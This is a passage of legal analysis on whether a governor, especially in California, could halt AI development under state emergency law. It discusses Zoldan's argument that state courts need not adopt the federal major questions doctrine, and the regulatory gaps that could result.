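A governor might also try to halt AI development under a state's emergency laws, especially in California, where several leading developers are based. *Nebraska* would not control that case, because the major questions doctrine is a way of reading federal statutes and state courts have the final say on what state statutes mean.

State courts can still copy the doctrine if they find it persuasive. Arizona's supreme court used language from *West Virginia v. EPA* in *Roberts v. State* (2022), a week after the federal ruling. Zoldan, in *The Major Questions Doctrine in the States*, argues that other states should not follow automatically, for three reasons:

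- State constitutions often divide the power to make policy differently from the federal one.
- Many state courts take a different approach to statutory text and to what legislators intended.
- The federal doctrine partly protects the states from federal agencies, but cities and counties do not stand in the same relation to their state.

Zoldan writes mainly about state agencies, and a governor's emergency order is a little different. But his first two reasons still seem to apply, because a state constitution may give its governor more or less power than the President has, and the court must still interpret the emergency law. The answer could therefore differ even between states whose laws have identical wording.

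Zoldan also warns that if federal and state courts both adopt the doctrine, they could leave gaps where no agency can regulate effectively. A halt could fall into such a gap. If a federal court ruled that the President lacked the power to order one, and California's courts ruled the same about the governor, training could continue until Congress or the state legislature passed a new law. Zoldan notes that some state legislatures can pass laws much more easily than Congress can.
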